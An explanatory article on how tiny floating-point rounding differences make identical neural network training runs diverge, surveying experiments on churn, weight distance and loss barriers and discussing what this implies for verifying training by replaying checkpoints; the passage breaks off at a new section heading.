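# How tiny numerical differences grow into divergent neural network training runs, and what this means for verification by replay

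## Training steps, floating-point rounding and replay

A neural network computes its output from its weights, a long list of numbers that training sets through many small corrections. Two runs with the same code, data, starting weights and random choices can still finish with different weights. These factors would determine the final weights if arithmetic were exact, but computers round their results and do not always round at the same points in the calculation. The first difference may be in the last digit of one number. Over thousands of further corrections it can grow until the two models give different answers to a noticeable share of questions.

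Rounding differences are a nuisance when repeating an experiment and a harder problem when checking someone else's. Verification by replay is a proposed way for an outsider, such as a regulator or a customer, to test a developer's account of how it trained a model. The outsider repeats parts of the run and compares the results with the developer's records. Rounding can cause mismatches even when the records are truthful, so the method depends on knowing how large those mismatches can get.

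### A training run as a map applied over and over

At each step the training program takes a batch, a small sample of the training data, and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs on that batch are. It then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose, and moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction. The plain version of this rule is stochastic gradient descent, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, use as the starting point for replay:

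Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η gₜ

Here Wₜ is all the weights after t steps, gₜ is the gradient of the average loss on the batch, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the update. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.5 whose gradient is 2 becomes 0.48.

Most training programs use a rule with some memory. Momentum keeps a decaying sum of past gradients and moves along that sum:

vₜ₊₁ = μ vₜ + gₜ

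Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η vₜ₊₁

With μ = 0.9, a common setting, a gradient still counts for about a third of its original strength ten steps later. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014 and which long was the usual choice for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

mₜ₊₁ = β₁ mₜ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

sₜ₊₁ = β₂ sₜ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η m̂ₜ₊₁ / (√ŝₜ₊₁ + ε)

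The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and this correction depends on the step number. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

These extra numbers are the optimizer state. Two models with identical weights but different optimizer states will diverge at the next step, so anyone who wants to resume a run needs both. *Checkmate* (2025) shows that both together can be enough. Engineers trained an image model for 500 steps, restoring the weights and optimizer state from a copy at every second step, and got a loss curve that lay on top of the curve from an uninterrupted run.

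*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) describes training as one map applied T times to the starting weights. At each step the map also takes an input ξₜ, which covers everything that affects the step but is not in the weights: the choice of batch, any random changes to the training images, and the hardware's rounding. With momentum or Adam, the map has to act on the weights and optimizer state together. The resulting sequence of states is the training trajectory. Each step starts from the previous step's output, so a rounding error made at step 10 becomes part of the starting point for step 11 and carries into every later step.

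### Floating-point numbers and the order of addition

Computers store most weights as floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. Float32 uses 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction, which gives about seven decimal digits. Bfloat16 also has eight exponent bits, so it covers about the same range, but it has only seven fraction bits, which gives between two and three decimal digits. The next float32 number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, or about 1.00000012, while the next bfloat16 number is 1.0078125.

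The gap between adjacent floating-point numbers grows with their size. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, give an example in which flipping the last bit of a float32 weight changes it from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, a difference of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. In bfloat16, the smallest possible change to a weight of that size is 65,536 times larger.

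A result that falls between two adjacent floating-point numbers is rounded to one of them, so the order of addition can change the sum. For example, a program might add 1 and two copies of 2⁻²⁴ in float32. The exact value of 1 + 2⁻²⁴ lies halfway between 1 and the next float32 number, and the usual rule for ties picks the one whose last bit is 0, which is 1. Adding the second copy gives 1 again. If the program adds the two small numbers first, it gets exactly 2⁻²³, and adding that to 1 gives 1 + 2⁻²³, which differs from 1 in the last bit. Warden, in *Why is it so difficult to retrain neural networks*, runs nearly the same case as a short program, with 0.00000005 as the small number, and gets 1 or 1.00000012 depending on the order.

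Swapping the two numbers in a floating-point addition doesn't change the result, but grouping the numbers in a longer sum differently can. The number of possible results rises quickly as sums get longer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a program that adds eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different results.

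*Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) starts from the standard model of rounding error, in which each operation returns the exact result times 1 + δ, where the size of δ is at most a constant u. For float32 u is 2⁻²⁴, and for bfloat16 it is 2⁻⁸. After n operations the relative error is at worst nu/(1 − nu), or roughly nu when nu is small. If the individual errors average to zero and earlier ones do not predict later ones, the error is more likely to be of the order of √n·u. For a float32 sum of 4,096 positive numbers, that means a relative error of about 2 × 10⁻⁴ at worst and typically of the order of 4 × 10⁻⁶. The worst-case formula requires nu to be less than 1, so it does not apply to a bfloat16 sum of that length, where nu is 16. GPUs, which do most training, commonly avoid this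 problem by adding in float32 and rounding to bfloat16 only at the end.

The √n estimate is uncertain because it assumes that rounding errors are independent and random. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) objects that researchers often make this assumption about GPUs but have rarely tested it, and that the differences come from systematic choices about how to group a sum. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) made microscopic changes to the inputs of two trained language models. Most of the changes vanished in rounding, but a few caused much larger jumps in the models' internal values. The models were answering prompts rather than being trained, but training uses the same arithmetic.

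### Why GPUs change the order

Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum, often of thousands of products. A GPU splits that sum among many small processors and then combines the parts. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of addition: each thread adds up the numbers it holds, the threads in a group merge their totals, and the groups merge theirs. If each thread holds more numbers, different numbers are added together first. The paper identifies this order as the main factor in whether two programs for the same operation agree to the last bit.

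On one machine, the order of additions may or may not change between runs. Warden attributes the changes to timing, because processors finish at unpredictable moments and the program adds their results as they arrive. This does happen with an atomic add, an instruction that guarantees every contribution is included in the total but does not fix the order. Many operations don't use atomic adds. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU and got identical bits each time. It also reports that a language model typically uses no atomic adds when it computes its output.

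Training also computes gradients, in the backward pass, and there the order often does vary. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the official notes for a widely used training library, three of its fast routines for attention (the part of a language model that relates words to each other) give exactly repeatable results in the forward pass but not, by default, in the backward pass. The notes also describe an optional feature of cuDNN, a library for image models, that causes variation by timing several algorithms and keeping the fastest. A chance delay can change which algorithm it picks on the next run. The effect on any single operation is small; Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003% in one cuDNN test. PyTorch has a setting that makes most operations repeatable, but usually slower.

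The order of additions can differ between chip types even when each chip gives identical results on every run. GPU libraries choose among many programs for the same multiplication based on the chip and the shapes of the matrices, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains, so two chips may run different programs. The circuits that multiply matrices also round differently from one generation to the next. Unless the user turns TF32 off, some work labeled float32 runs in that format, which cuts the inputs to ten fraction bits. Spreading the same batch over a different number of GPUs also changes the matrix shapes, which may change the order of additions.

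Swapping one chip for another of the same type doesn't seem to change the results. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran language models on A100 cards from two cloud providers and got identical bits when the software, batch size and number format also matched. The experiments tested only inference, so they don't show whether the backward pass would match too.

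### A perturbation, numerical noise and a new seed

Divergence is the growing difference between trajectories that were once the same or nearly the same. Studies of divergence create this difference in several ways, and their results are easy to mix up.

A perturbation is a change to the weights at one point in training. Kwok and colleagues train a network for t steps, copy it, add a small amount to the copy's weights, and train both to the end with the same batches, the same image alterations and deterministic arithmetic. Any difference between the two final networks therefore comes from that change. Summers and Dinneen changed a single bit in the weights, which produced nearly as much variation among the final models as every other source of randomness.

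Numerical noise is the rounding difference between honest runs, and each training step introduces more of it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) treats it as an explicit input to training, alongside the data and the settings. At any point, the difference between two runs combines recent rounding errors with the effects of earlier ones, which training may have enlarged or shrunk.

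A new random seed changes far more than rounding does, because the seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, including the starting weights, the order of the data and the alterations to images. Two runs with different seeds usually share only the training recipe from the first step. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) uses a separate seed for each of these three choices, and its training runs repeat exactly when all three seeds are fixed. Seeds do not control the order of atomic adds, however.

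A verifier who replays a run knows the declared seeds and batches, so if the declaration is true, the replay should differ from the original only by numerical noise. Experiments that change the seed show how different two honestly trained models can end up, but they provide little information about the mismatch after fifty steps from a shared state. Perturbation experiments are more relevant because they show how training changes an existing error. In this literature, "training noise" often means a new batch order, which is a much larger disturbance than rounding.

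### Measuring the difference between models

Weight distance is the size of the difference between two models' weight vectors. It is usually the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each weight. Weight distance can overstate how differently two models behave, because reordering the neurons in a layer changes the weights a lot without changing the outputs.

The spread of accuracy is the standard deviation of test accuracy over many runs of the same recipe. It does not show whether two models with equal scores fail on the same examples. It can also be an incomplete description of the scores themselves. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) trained each of 186 setups with 100 seeds and often found lopsided distributions or extreme outliers, which an average conceals.

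Prediction churn is the share of test examples on which two models give different answers. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of one classifier with 90% accuracy and another with 91%. If the better one is right wherever the other is, churn is 1%. If they never fail on the same example, churn is 19%, the sum of their error rates. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, retrained small chemistry models on resampled data, a bigger change than rounding. Accuracy moved by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, while 8.0% to 21.8% of predictions flipped. Churn doesn't account for confidence, so it counts a flip between two nearly tied answers the same as any other flip, and misses a large change in probability that leaves the top answer in place.

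### Replay in its simplest form

Re-running the whole of a large training run would cost as much as the original, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adds that the repeat would gradually drift away from the original because of hardware noise. Replay in segments eases both problems. Jia and colleagues set out the basic procedure in their formal proof-of-learning scheme:

1. During training, the developer saves the state every k steps. Each saved state is a checkpoint, and k is the checkpoint interval. The developer also records which data went into each batch.
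2. The verifier picks a segment, loads the checkpoint at its start and runs the same k steps on the recorded batches.
3. The verifier measures the distance between the weights this produces and the weights the developer saved at the end of the segment. This is the reproduction error.
4. If the error is within a set tolerance, the segment passes.

Each replay begins from the developer's own saved state, so differences from earlier segments do not carry over, and any new difference has only k steps to grow. This works only if the checkpoint is complete. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a recent version for models of up to 500,000 weights, the checkpoint includes the weights, the optimizer state and the state of the random image alterations. *SciCheck* also divides the error by the distance the weights moved during the replayed segment. On that scale, 0 is a perfect match,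 and a developer who skipped the training and saved the same weights at both ends of the segment would score 1.

Nguyen and colleagues set the tolerance by having the verifier train a model under the same recipe, replay segments of that run, and multiply the largest error by ten, with a small minimum. A tolerance that is too tight causes false rejections, in which an honest developer fails because of numerical noise, but loosening it too much lets a dishonest developer change the training and still pass.

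Each training step adds its own rounding error. It also acts on the difference that earlier steps left behind, and may multiply it. To estimate how far an honest replay of k steps can end up from the saved checkpoint, a verifier therefore needs to know how much the steps can multiply earlier differences, as well as the number format and k.

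## Evidence that one changed bit matters as much as a new random seed

In 2021, Summers and Dinneen tested how much training can amplify a small difference by making the smallest change the number format allows and training to the end of the run. They used mostly small image models. For most of the networks they tried, the finished models differed about as much as models trained from different seeds. In the exceptions, the size of the effect depends on how it is measured. Evidence from transformer language models came later, and there is much less of it.

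### Varying one source of randomness at a time

Summers and Dinneen used separate seeds for the starting weights, the order of the data and the alterations to the images. To test one source of randomness, they trained 100 models, using a different seed for that source each time and keeping the other seeds fixed. The cuDNN library has no seed, only a switch between a repeatable mode and a faster mode whose results vary. They used the repeatable mode while testing the other sources, then tested cuDNN itself by fixing all the seeds and turning that mode off.

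Their main test model was ResNet-14, a 14-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes. Each run lasted 500 epochs, or passes through the training data, and reached about 90% accuracy. They measured the spread of accuracy, prediction churn, the spread of the test loss, the correlation between two models' outputs, and the accuracy gained by averaging two models' predictions. That gain would be zero if the two models made identical predictions.

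| What differed between runs | Accuracy spread (points) | Loss spread | Churn | Correlation | Gain from averaging (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 0.0074 | 10.7% | 0.872 | 1.82 |
| Data order | 0.25 | 0.0082 | 10.6% | 0.871 | 1.81 |
| Image alterations | 0.23 | 0.0072 | 10.7% | 0.872 | 1.83 |
| cuDNN rounding | 0.22 | 0.0083 | 10.5% | 0.873 | 1.76 |
| All of these together | 0.26 | 0.0072 | 10.7% | 0.871 | 1.82 |
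| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 0.0068 | 10.6% | 0.874 | 1.82 |

The rows are nearly identical. Any one source seems to bring the variation to its full level, and the others add almost nothing. If the effects of four independent sources added together, the combined accuracy spread would be about 0.47 points, but the measured spread is 0.26.

### The one-bit experiment

In the runs for the last row, every seed was the same and cuDNN was in its deterministic mode. The only difference was one randomly chosen weight in the first layer, which Summers and Dinneen moved up or down to the next float32 number before training.

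In one such pair, the two models' accuracies were 0.18 points apart after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three, when one model classified 41.27% of the test pictures correctly and the other 30.85%. With batches of 512, an epoch is about 98 steps, so the gap grew this large in fewer than 300 steps.

The 10-point gap appeared when accuracy was changing by several points per epoch, so a model that was slightly ahead in training could look far better. By the end of training, the changed model had 90.12% accuracy and the original had 90.0%. The lasting difference is in which pictures the models get wrong. Across 100 runs with one changed bit, two models disagreed on 10.6% of the test set on average.

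No single training setting seems to cause the divergence. Summers and Dinneen tried momentum values from 0 to 0.999, switched to Adam, limited the size of the gradients, and varied the learning rate and the length of training. None of these changes made the finished models more alike without lowering their accuracy.

### Other networks, and two exceptions

The same comparison on other models and datasets gave these results:

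| Model and data | Churn, one bit | Churn, all sources | Accuracy spread, one bit | Accuracy spread, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6, CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 20.1% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 4.8% | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| ShuffleNetv2, CIFAR-10 | 8.3% | 8.4% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 6.5% | 6.6% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 20.6% | 20.7% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
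| One fully connected hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 23.4% | 24.9% | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| One convolutional hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 12.7% | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.30% | 0.56% | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| Linear model, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 5.5% | 0.00 | 0.10 |

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and each of its rows uses 20 runs instead of 100. Summers and Dinneen also trained a small recurrent network to predict words in Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Changing one bit produced 17.7% churn, compared with 17.4% for all sources together. The spread of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 0.19 for one changed bit and 0.18 for all sources together.

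The effect disappears in linear models. A linear model has no hidden layers, and its loss is convex, or shaped like a single bowl, so every run with a suitable learning rate ends at the same lowest value. In the experiment, models with one changed bit also stayed extremely close to the unchanged model throughout training, and the final models agreed on every test picture. Adding one hidden layer increased the spread of the loss by a factor of more than 10,000. The linear models used the same kind of arithmetic, so rounding alone cannot cause the divergence, and something in how deeper networks train must enlarge the difference.

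The effect is smaller on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. These models had about 99% accuracy, and changing one bit produced 0.30% churn, compared with 0.56% for all sources. The network with one convolutional hidden layer shows a similar ratio. Summers and Dinneen suggest that the size of the effect depends on the model, its capacity and how far it overfits, but they did not separate these factors. Task difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the convolutional and fully connected models in the table behaved differently on the same task.

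### From one bit to every other source

Summers and Dinneen use the one-bit result to explain why such different kinds of randomness have such similar effects. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Moving one weight to the next floating-point number is the smallest change that anyone can make to it.
2. In a deep network, this change alone leads to about as much variation among finished models as all the usual sources together.
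3. Any source of randomness that affects the result must change at least one weight by at least this much at some point.
4. A change that is larger, touches more weights or comes later leads to at least as much variation.
5. So any source that touches the weights at all causes at least as much variation as the single bit.

The arithmetic premises are nearly true by definition, and the tables support the claim about deep networks. The assumption about larger and later changes is the most open to doubt. A bigger disturbance does not necessarily cause a bigger final difference, and its direction may matter too. Kwok and colleagues found that late in training, a disturbance along a batch's gradient had a different effect from a random one of the same size. Timing could also matter, although delaying the randomness until after 50 of the 500 epochs hardly reduced the variation in the original experiment.

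With every seed fixed, rounding in cuDNN produced 10.5% churn. This direct measurement supports the conclusion in the case that matters most here, without relying on the one-bit runs. The Penn Treebank result doesn't quite fit a strict reading, because one changed bit there produced slightly more churn than all sources together. Summers and Dinneen warn that such reversals can happen because all the one-bit runs share one fixed set of seeds, and a different set might give a slightly different figure. They repeated some tests with other fixed seeds and reached the same general conclusions.

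### What "as large as a seed" means on each measure

The results are consistent across all five measures for ResNet-14, but not for MNIST. On MNIST, changing one bit produces 76% of the accuracy spread that all sources of variation produce together, but only 54% of the churn and 16% of the gain from averaging two models. Judged by accuracy alone, the changed bit seems nearly as disruptive as a new seed, although the small gain from averaging suggests that the models stayed rather similar.

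Accuracy spread is the least informative of these measures, for a reason that *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* makes precise. The paper's experiments include 60,000 repeated runs of a 64-epoch CIFAR-10 recipe. At that length, whether a network failed on one picture was almost unrelated to whether it failed on another, beyond the fact that some pictures are harder. If εᵢ is the share of runs that get picture i wrong and there are n pictures, independent errors imply

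variance of accuracy = (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This formula predicted a spread of 0.145 points, and the measured one was 0.149.

The formula also links accuracy spread to churn. The probability that exactly one of two runs gets picture i right is 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). If d is the average of this probability over the n test pictures, the accuracy spread is √(d/2n). Churn is at least d, because it also counts pictures that both models get wrong in different ways. With 10.6% churn and 10,000 pictures, the predicted spread is therefore at most about 0.23 points, close to the 0.21 and 0.26 that Summers and Dinneen measured. The match in accuracy spread thus mostly follows from the match in churn and adds little evidence.

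Because the accuracy spread also scales with the square root of d, large differences in d produce smaller differences in the spread. Halving d lowers the spread by only 29%. On MNIST, the one-bit runs had 54% of the full churn. If d falls in proportion to churn, their accuracy spread would be about 73% of the full spread, and the measured figure was 76%.

For fully trained networks, most of the spread in test accuracy comes from testing on only 10,000 pictures, so an equal spread doesn't show that the runs differ in quality. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* estimates that the variance of these networks' accuracy is about 20 times smaller on the whole population of pictures than on the test set. A seed that did well on one half of the test set did almost no better than average on the other half.

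The same paper also reports a variant of the one-bit experiment that slightly changed a single weight at the start, and the result depended on how long training lasted. After short training, pairs that differed by one weight disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of predictions, while pairs with entirely different seeds disagreed on about 8.5%. After long training, the two rates were almost the same. The original experiment shows a faint trace of this pattern. Churn was 10.3% for one bit and 10.6% for a new seed after 200 epochs, and 10.6% and 10.7% after 500. One changed bit therefore matters about as much as a new seed in long runs, but may matter less in shorter ones.

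A verifier comparing checkpoints would usually measure the distance between their weights. None of these figures is a weight distance, so that evidence has to come from other experiments.

### Noise from hardware and software

A one-bit change at the start approximates the effect of rounding, which disturbs every step. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) tested that effect directly by removing every source of randomness except the hardware. Five runs on a CPU then gave identical predictions, but on a GPU, with the starting weights, batches and image alterations fixed, the weights diverged within 100 steps and the final churn was significant.

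In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) separated two kinds of noise. Algorithmic noise comes from random starting weights, data order, image alterations and random layers. Implementation noise comes from the order of floating-point additions. They trained networks with both kinds, each kind alone, and neither, on several types of Nvidia GPU. Most results are averages over ten runs, or five for ImageNet.

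Average accuracy hardly differed between the sources of noise. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored 76.60% with implementation noise alone, 76.61% with algorithmic noise alone and 76.58% with both, with standard deviations of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10 points. Such figures are a poor basis for ranking the two kinds of noise, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter, and one estimated from five runs by more. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, implementation noise produced a larger standard deviation in accuracy than algorithmic noise on one GPU type (0.13 against 0.05 points) and a smaller one on another (0.09 against 0.19).

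Implementation noise alone produced less churn and weight distance than algorithmic noise did, though still a substantial amount. This result is somewhat weaker than that of the ResNet-14 experiments, where the effects were nearly equal. The two projects used different networks, software and training recipes. Training length might also explain part of the gap, but neither set of results settles the question. Both are consistent with the practical conclusion of Zhuang and colleagues that removing only some sources of noise does little to make trained models more alike, because the remaining sources are enough to make them diverge.

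They also found that accuracy on a single class varied far more between runs than overall accuracy did. On CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, they trained a ResNet-18 to recognise an attribute that only some faces have. Error rates for men and for older people varied the most from run to run. These groups had few positive examples. For example, 1,387 images showed men with the attribute, compared with 22,880 that showed women with it.

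Zhuang and colleagues interpret this as noise affecting underrepresented groups most. Part of the spread may instead come from sample size, because an error rate measured on fewer pictures varies more, just as accuracy does on a small test set. If the test images have the same proportions, they include about 16 times as many positive examples for women as for men. This alone would make the rate of missed positives vary about four times as much for men, even if every individual picture were equally uncertain. A member of the smaller group would still face a less predictable error rate, but the spread does not by itself prove that noise changes the predictions for that group more often.

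### Language-model pretraining

The evidence so far comes from small networks, nearly all of them for images. Research on numerical noise in large language models has often looked at inference rather than training. For example, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares a model's answers across number formats and running conditions. The weights stay fixed during inference, so errors can't grow over training steps.

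The most direct evidence on pretraining comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. Their main subject is how models respond to prompts designed to get around a refusal. To study this, they retrained a public transformer twice from bit-identical starting weights, using the published code, data and seed. The model has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) over 69,369 steps.

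Three short runs were compared step by step before the full reruns. Two ran on the same machine and the third on another machine with the same type of GPU. After step 1, 93 to 96 of the model's 99 blocks of weights already differed between any two runs, by about 2.5 parts in a million overall. By step 100, the weight distance was about 2% of the size of the weights, and it was nearly the same across machines as on one machine.

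This did not show up immediately in the training logs, which recorded the loss to four digits. The first visible difference in the loss appeared between step 7 and step 26. Chang and colleagues suspect that the backward pass of attention is the source, but they did not isolate it.

By the end of the run, models trained with the same seed were almost as far apart as models trained with different seeds. Two models with different seeds ended 1.42 apart, measured as a multiple of the size of the weights. This is about √2, the distance between two vectors of equal length at right angles, as expected for unrelated models. The first rerun ended 1.34 from the original, or 94% of the distance between models with different seeds. The two reruns, which shared hardware and software as well as the seed, ended 1.32 apart, or 93%. Both percentages were already about 85% at step 2,500, less than 4% of the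 way through the run.

The percentages slightly understate how similar the models still were, because a small overlap between two vectors shortens the distance between them by only about half as much. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The shared start left a small similarity of 0.11 between the first rerun and the original, compared with 0.0004 for different seeds.

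Held-out loss did not distinguish the reruns from the originals. After step 10,000, the reruns' loss stayed within 0.011 of the average of three published runs, which themselves differed from that average by up to 0.008. Chang and colleagues also compared the models' behavior by giving every model the same safety training and measuring how often it failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Across prompts, these rates correlated at 0.844 between models pretrained from the same seed, 0.814 between models pretrained from different seeds, and 0.985 between two models built on the same pretraining run. Compared with using different seeds, repeating the seed therefore raised the correlation about 18% as much as sharing the pretraining run did. That figure may be too high, since on harmless prompts the same-seed models were less alike than the different-seed ones, and only three published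 runs were available for comparison.

A smaller experiment in the same project shows how easily this can mislead someone checking a run. Before training at 1 billion parameters, the team retrained a published 150-million-parameter model and predicted that its perplexity on eleven sets of text would stay within 1% of the published values. The largest difference was 4.7%. To check whether they had made a mistake, they started a third run with the same code, seed and settings as their own repeat. Depending on the step, those two runs differed by 2.6% to 15.6% on the worst-matching set of text, so the 1% limit was too tight for an honest rerun.

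### Language-model fine-tuning

Numerical noise had a smaller effect than a new seed in one test of fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Chang and colleagues trained their models first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers, for a total of about 16,000 steps. When they repeated this with the same starting model and the same seeds, numerical noise left the finished weights 6.4 apart in L2 distance. Changing the seed, which here sets only the order of the data, left them 34.3 apart, about five times as far.

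That figure comes from a single pair, but a larger comparison supports the same conclusion. The team retrained twelve models with the stored numbers divided differently among the GPUs, which changed the order and grouping of the additions. The pairs ended 9.0 apart on average, about a quarter of the distance that a new seed produced. After correcting for the randomness of sampled answers, the researchers found that the two models in each pair were as consistent with each other on the jailbreak prompts as each was with itself.

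This ratio varies between fine-tuning setups. On a different model of the same size, OLMo 2 1B, the team repeated only the stage that trains on pairs of answers. Numerical noise moved the weights by 1.67, which is 55% of the roughly 3.05 that a new seed moved them. The models' refusals still matched more closely after a repeat with the same seed than after a change of seed.

Fine-tuning starts from organised weights and usually takes much smaller steps than pretraining, and either could keep two runs from diverging. Kwok and colleagues found support for part of this explanation when they deliberately perturbed networks. Pretrained networks withstood disturbances orders of magnitude larger than freshly initialized ones did. But more pretraining didn't always help. They fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps, and on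 two of the five tasks the longest-trained version was the least stable. They measured stability by the loss barrier, which is the most that the loss rises, along the straight line between two models' weights, above the level expected from averaging the losses at the two ends. In some cases, longer pretraining also made fine-tuning OLMo on math problems less stable.

Weight distance and loss barriers rose together in the image models but showed little or no correlation in those fine-tuned language models. A distance of 6.4 may therefore correspond to different loss barriers in different fine-tuning jobs.

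Direct evidence from transformer training runs that differ only in numerical noise is scarce. For complete pretraining runs at 1 billion parameters, it consists largely of one project's pair of reruns and their comparisons with an original trained on different hardware and software. The fine-tuning evidence covers more models, but they are no larger, and the twelve-pair comparison included a deliberate change in how the GPUs shared the work. The computing time required is an obvious reason for the gap. Each rerun took about 745 GPU-hours on H200s, and Chang and colleagues cite 7-billion-parameter models that each took about 15,000 GPU-hours on older A100s. Those larger runs had different starting weights, so they can't isolate the effect of rounding. Any estimate of how quickly and how far two honest runs of a frontier model would diverge is still an extrapolation from far smaller models.

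## When in training a small change makes a lasting difference

In a long run, a one-bit change before the first step usually has about as much effect as a new seed. But a verifier may replay a segment from any part of training, and the same change could matter less at step 10,000 than at step 0. Several groups have found that image models are most sensitive at the very start of training and soon become less so. This seems to contradict Summers and Dinneen's finding that random differences introduced a tenth of the way through training still produced almost the full spread of accuracy. The studies on each side measured the difference between finished models in different ways, which explains most of the conflict.

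### Loss barriers

If two models have the same layout of neurons, averaging their weights one by one gives a third model. Mixtures in other proportions give further models, and all of them lie on a straight line between the first two. The loss barrier is the largest rise along this line above the loss expected from its two ends. For weights W and W′ and a loss ℓ, Kwok and colleagues define it as

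B(W, W′) = max over α from 0 to 1 of [ ℓ(αW + (1 − α)W′) − αℓ(W) − (1 − α)ℓ(W′) ]

where α is the share of the first model in the mixture. In practice they calculate the loss on the training data at 11 evenly spaced values of α and take the largest rise.

Two models can both have zero loss and still have a high barrier between them. Suppose a network must output the absolute value of x, and its training examples are x = 1 and x = −1. It has two hidden neurons. Each multiplies x by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. Model A has the weights 1 and −1, and model B has −1 and 1. Both always give the right answer. A quarter of the way from A to B, the weights are 0.5 and −0.5, so the output is half of what it should be and the loss is 0.25. Halfway, the weights are both 0, so the network always outputs 0. Its squared error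 is then 1 on both examples, so the barrier is 1.

In this example, A and B are the same network with its neurons listed in a different order. Swapping B's neurons turns it into A and removes the barrier. A barrier alone therefore doesn't prove that two models behave differently. For this reason, researchers often try to realign the neurons before measuring the barrier.

If the loss forms a single bowl, or basin, in a region that contains both models, no mixture of them can have a loss above the expected level. A positive barrier therefore shows that the models do not share such a basin. A barrier near zero does not prove that they do, but researchers commonly treat it as a sign of this.

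### Splitting a run in two

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used barriers to find when the course of training becomes settled. They trained an image network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and image alterations. They then measured the error rate of mixtures of the two copies' weights, and treated the copies as connected if this rate rose less than two percentage points above the average of the copies' own error rates.

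When they split the run at the first step, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing in every network except a small one for handwritten digits. Later splits gave lower barriers, and all the networks reached a point after which the copies stayed connected:

| Network and data | Copies connected if split after | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | the start | 0% |
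| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 28 epochs | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 18 epochs | 20% |

These figures are for test images. On the training images, the ResNet-50 copies became connected later, and the Inception-v3 copies were not connected at any split tested.

A late split also gives the copies less time to move apart, which could have produced the same pattern. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests, training every copy for the full number of steps after the split, and found barriers indistinguishable from the earlier ones. The networks also still had room to improve when they reached this point. After 2,000 steps, ResNet-20 got about 25% of the test pictures wrong, compared with 8.3% at the end.

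*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar image dataset with 100 classes. The barrier fell to about zero when Fort and colleagues split the run after two or three epochs. They called the period before this chaotic, meaning that batch order determined which basin the network ended in. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar fall for the much deeper ResNet-110. After late splits, the loss along the line between the copies was fairly even, but its curvature still varied considerably.

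### One perturbation followed by identical training

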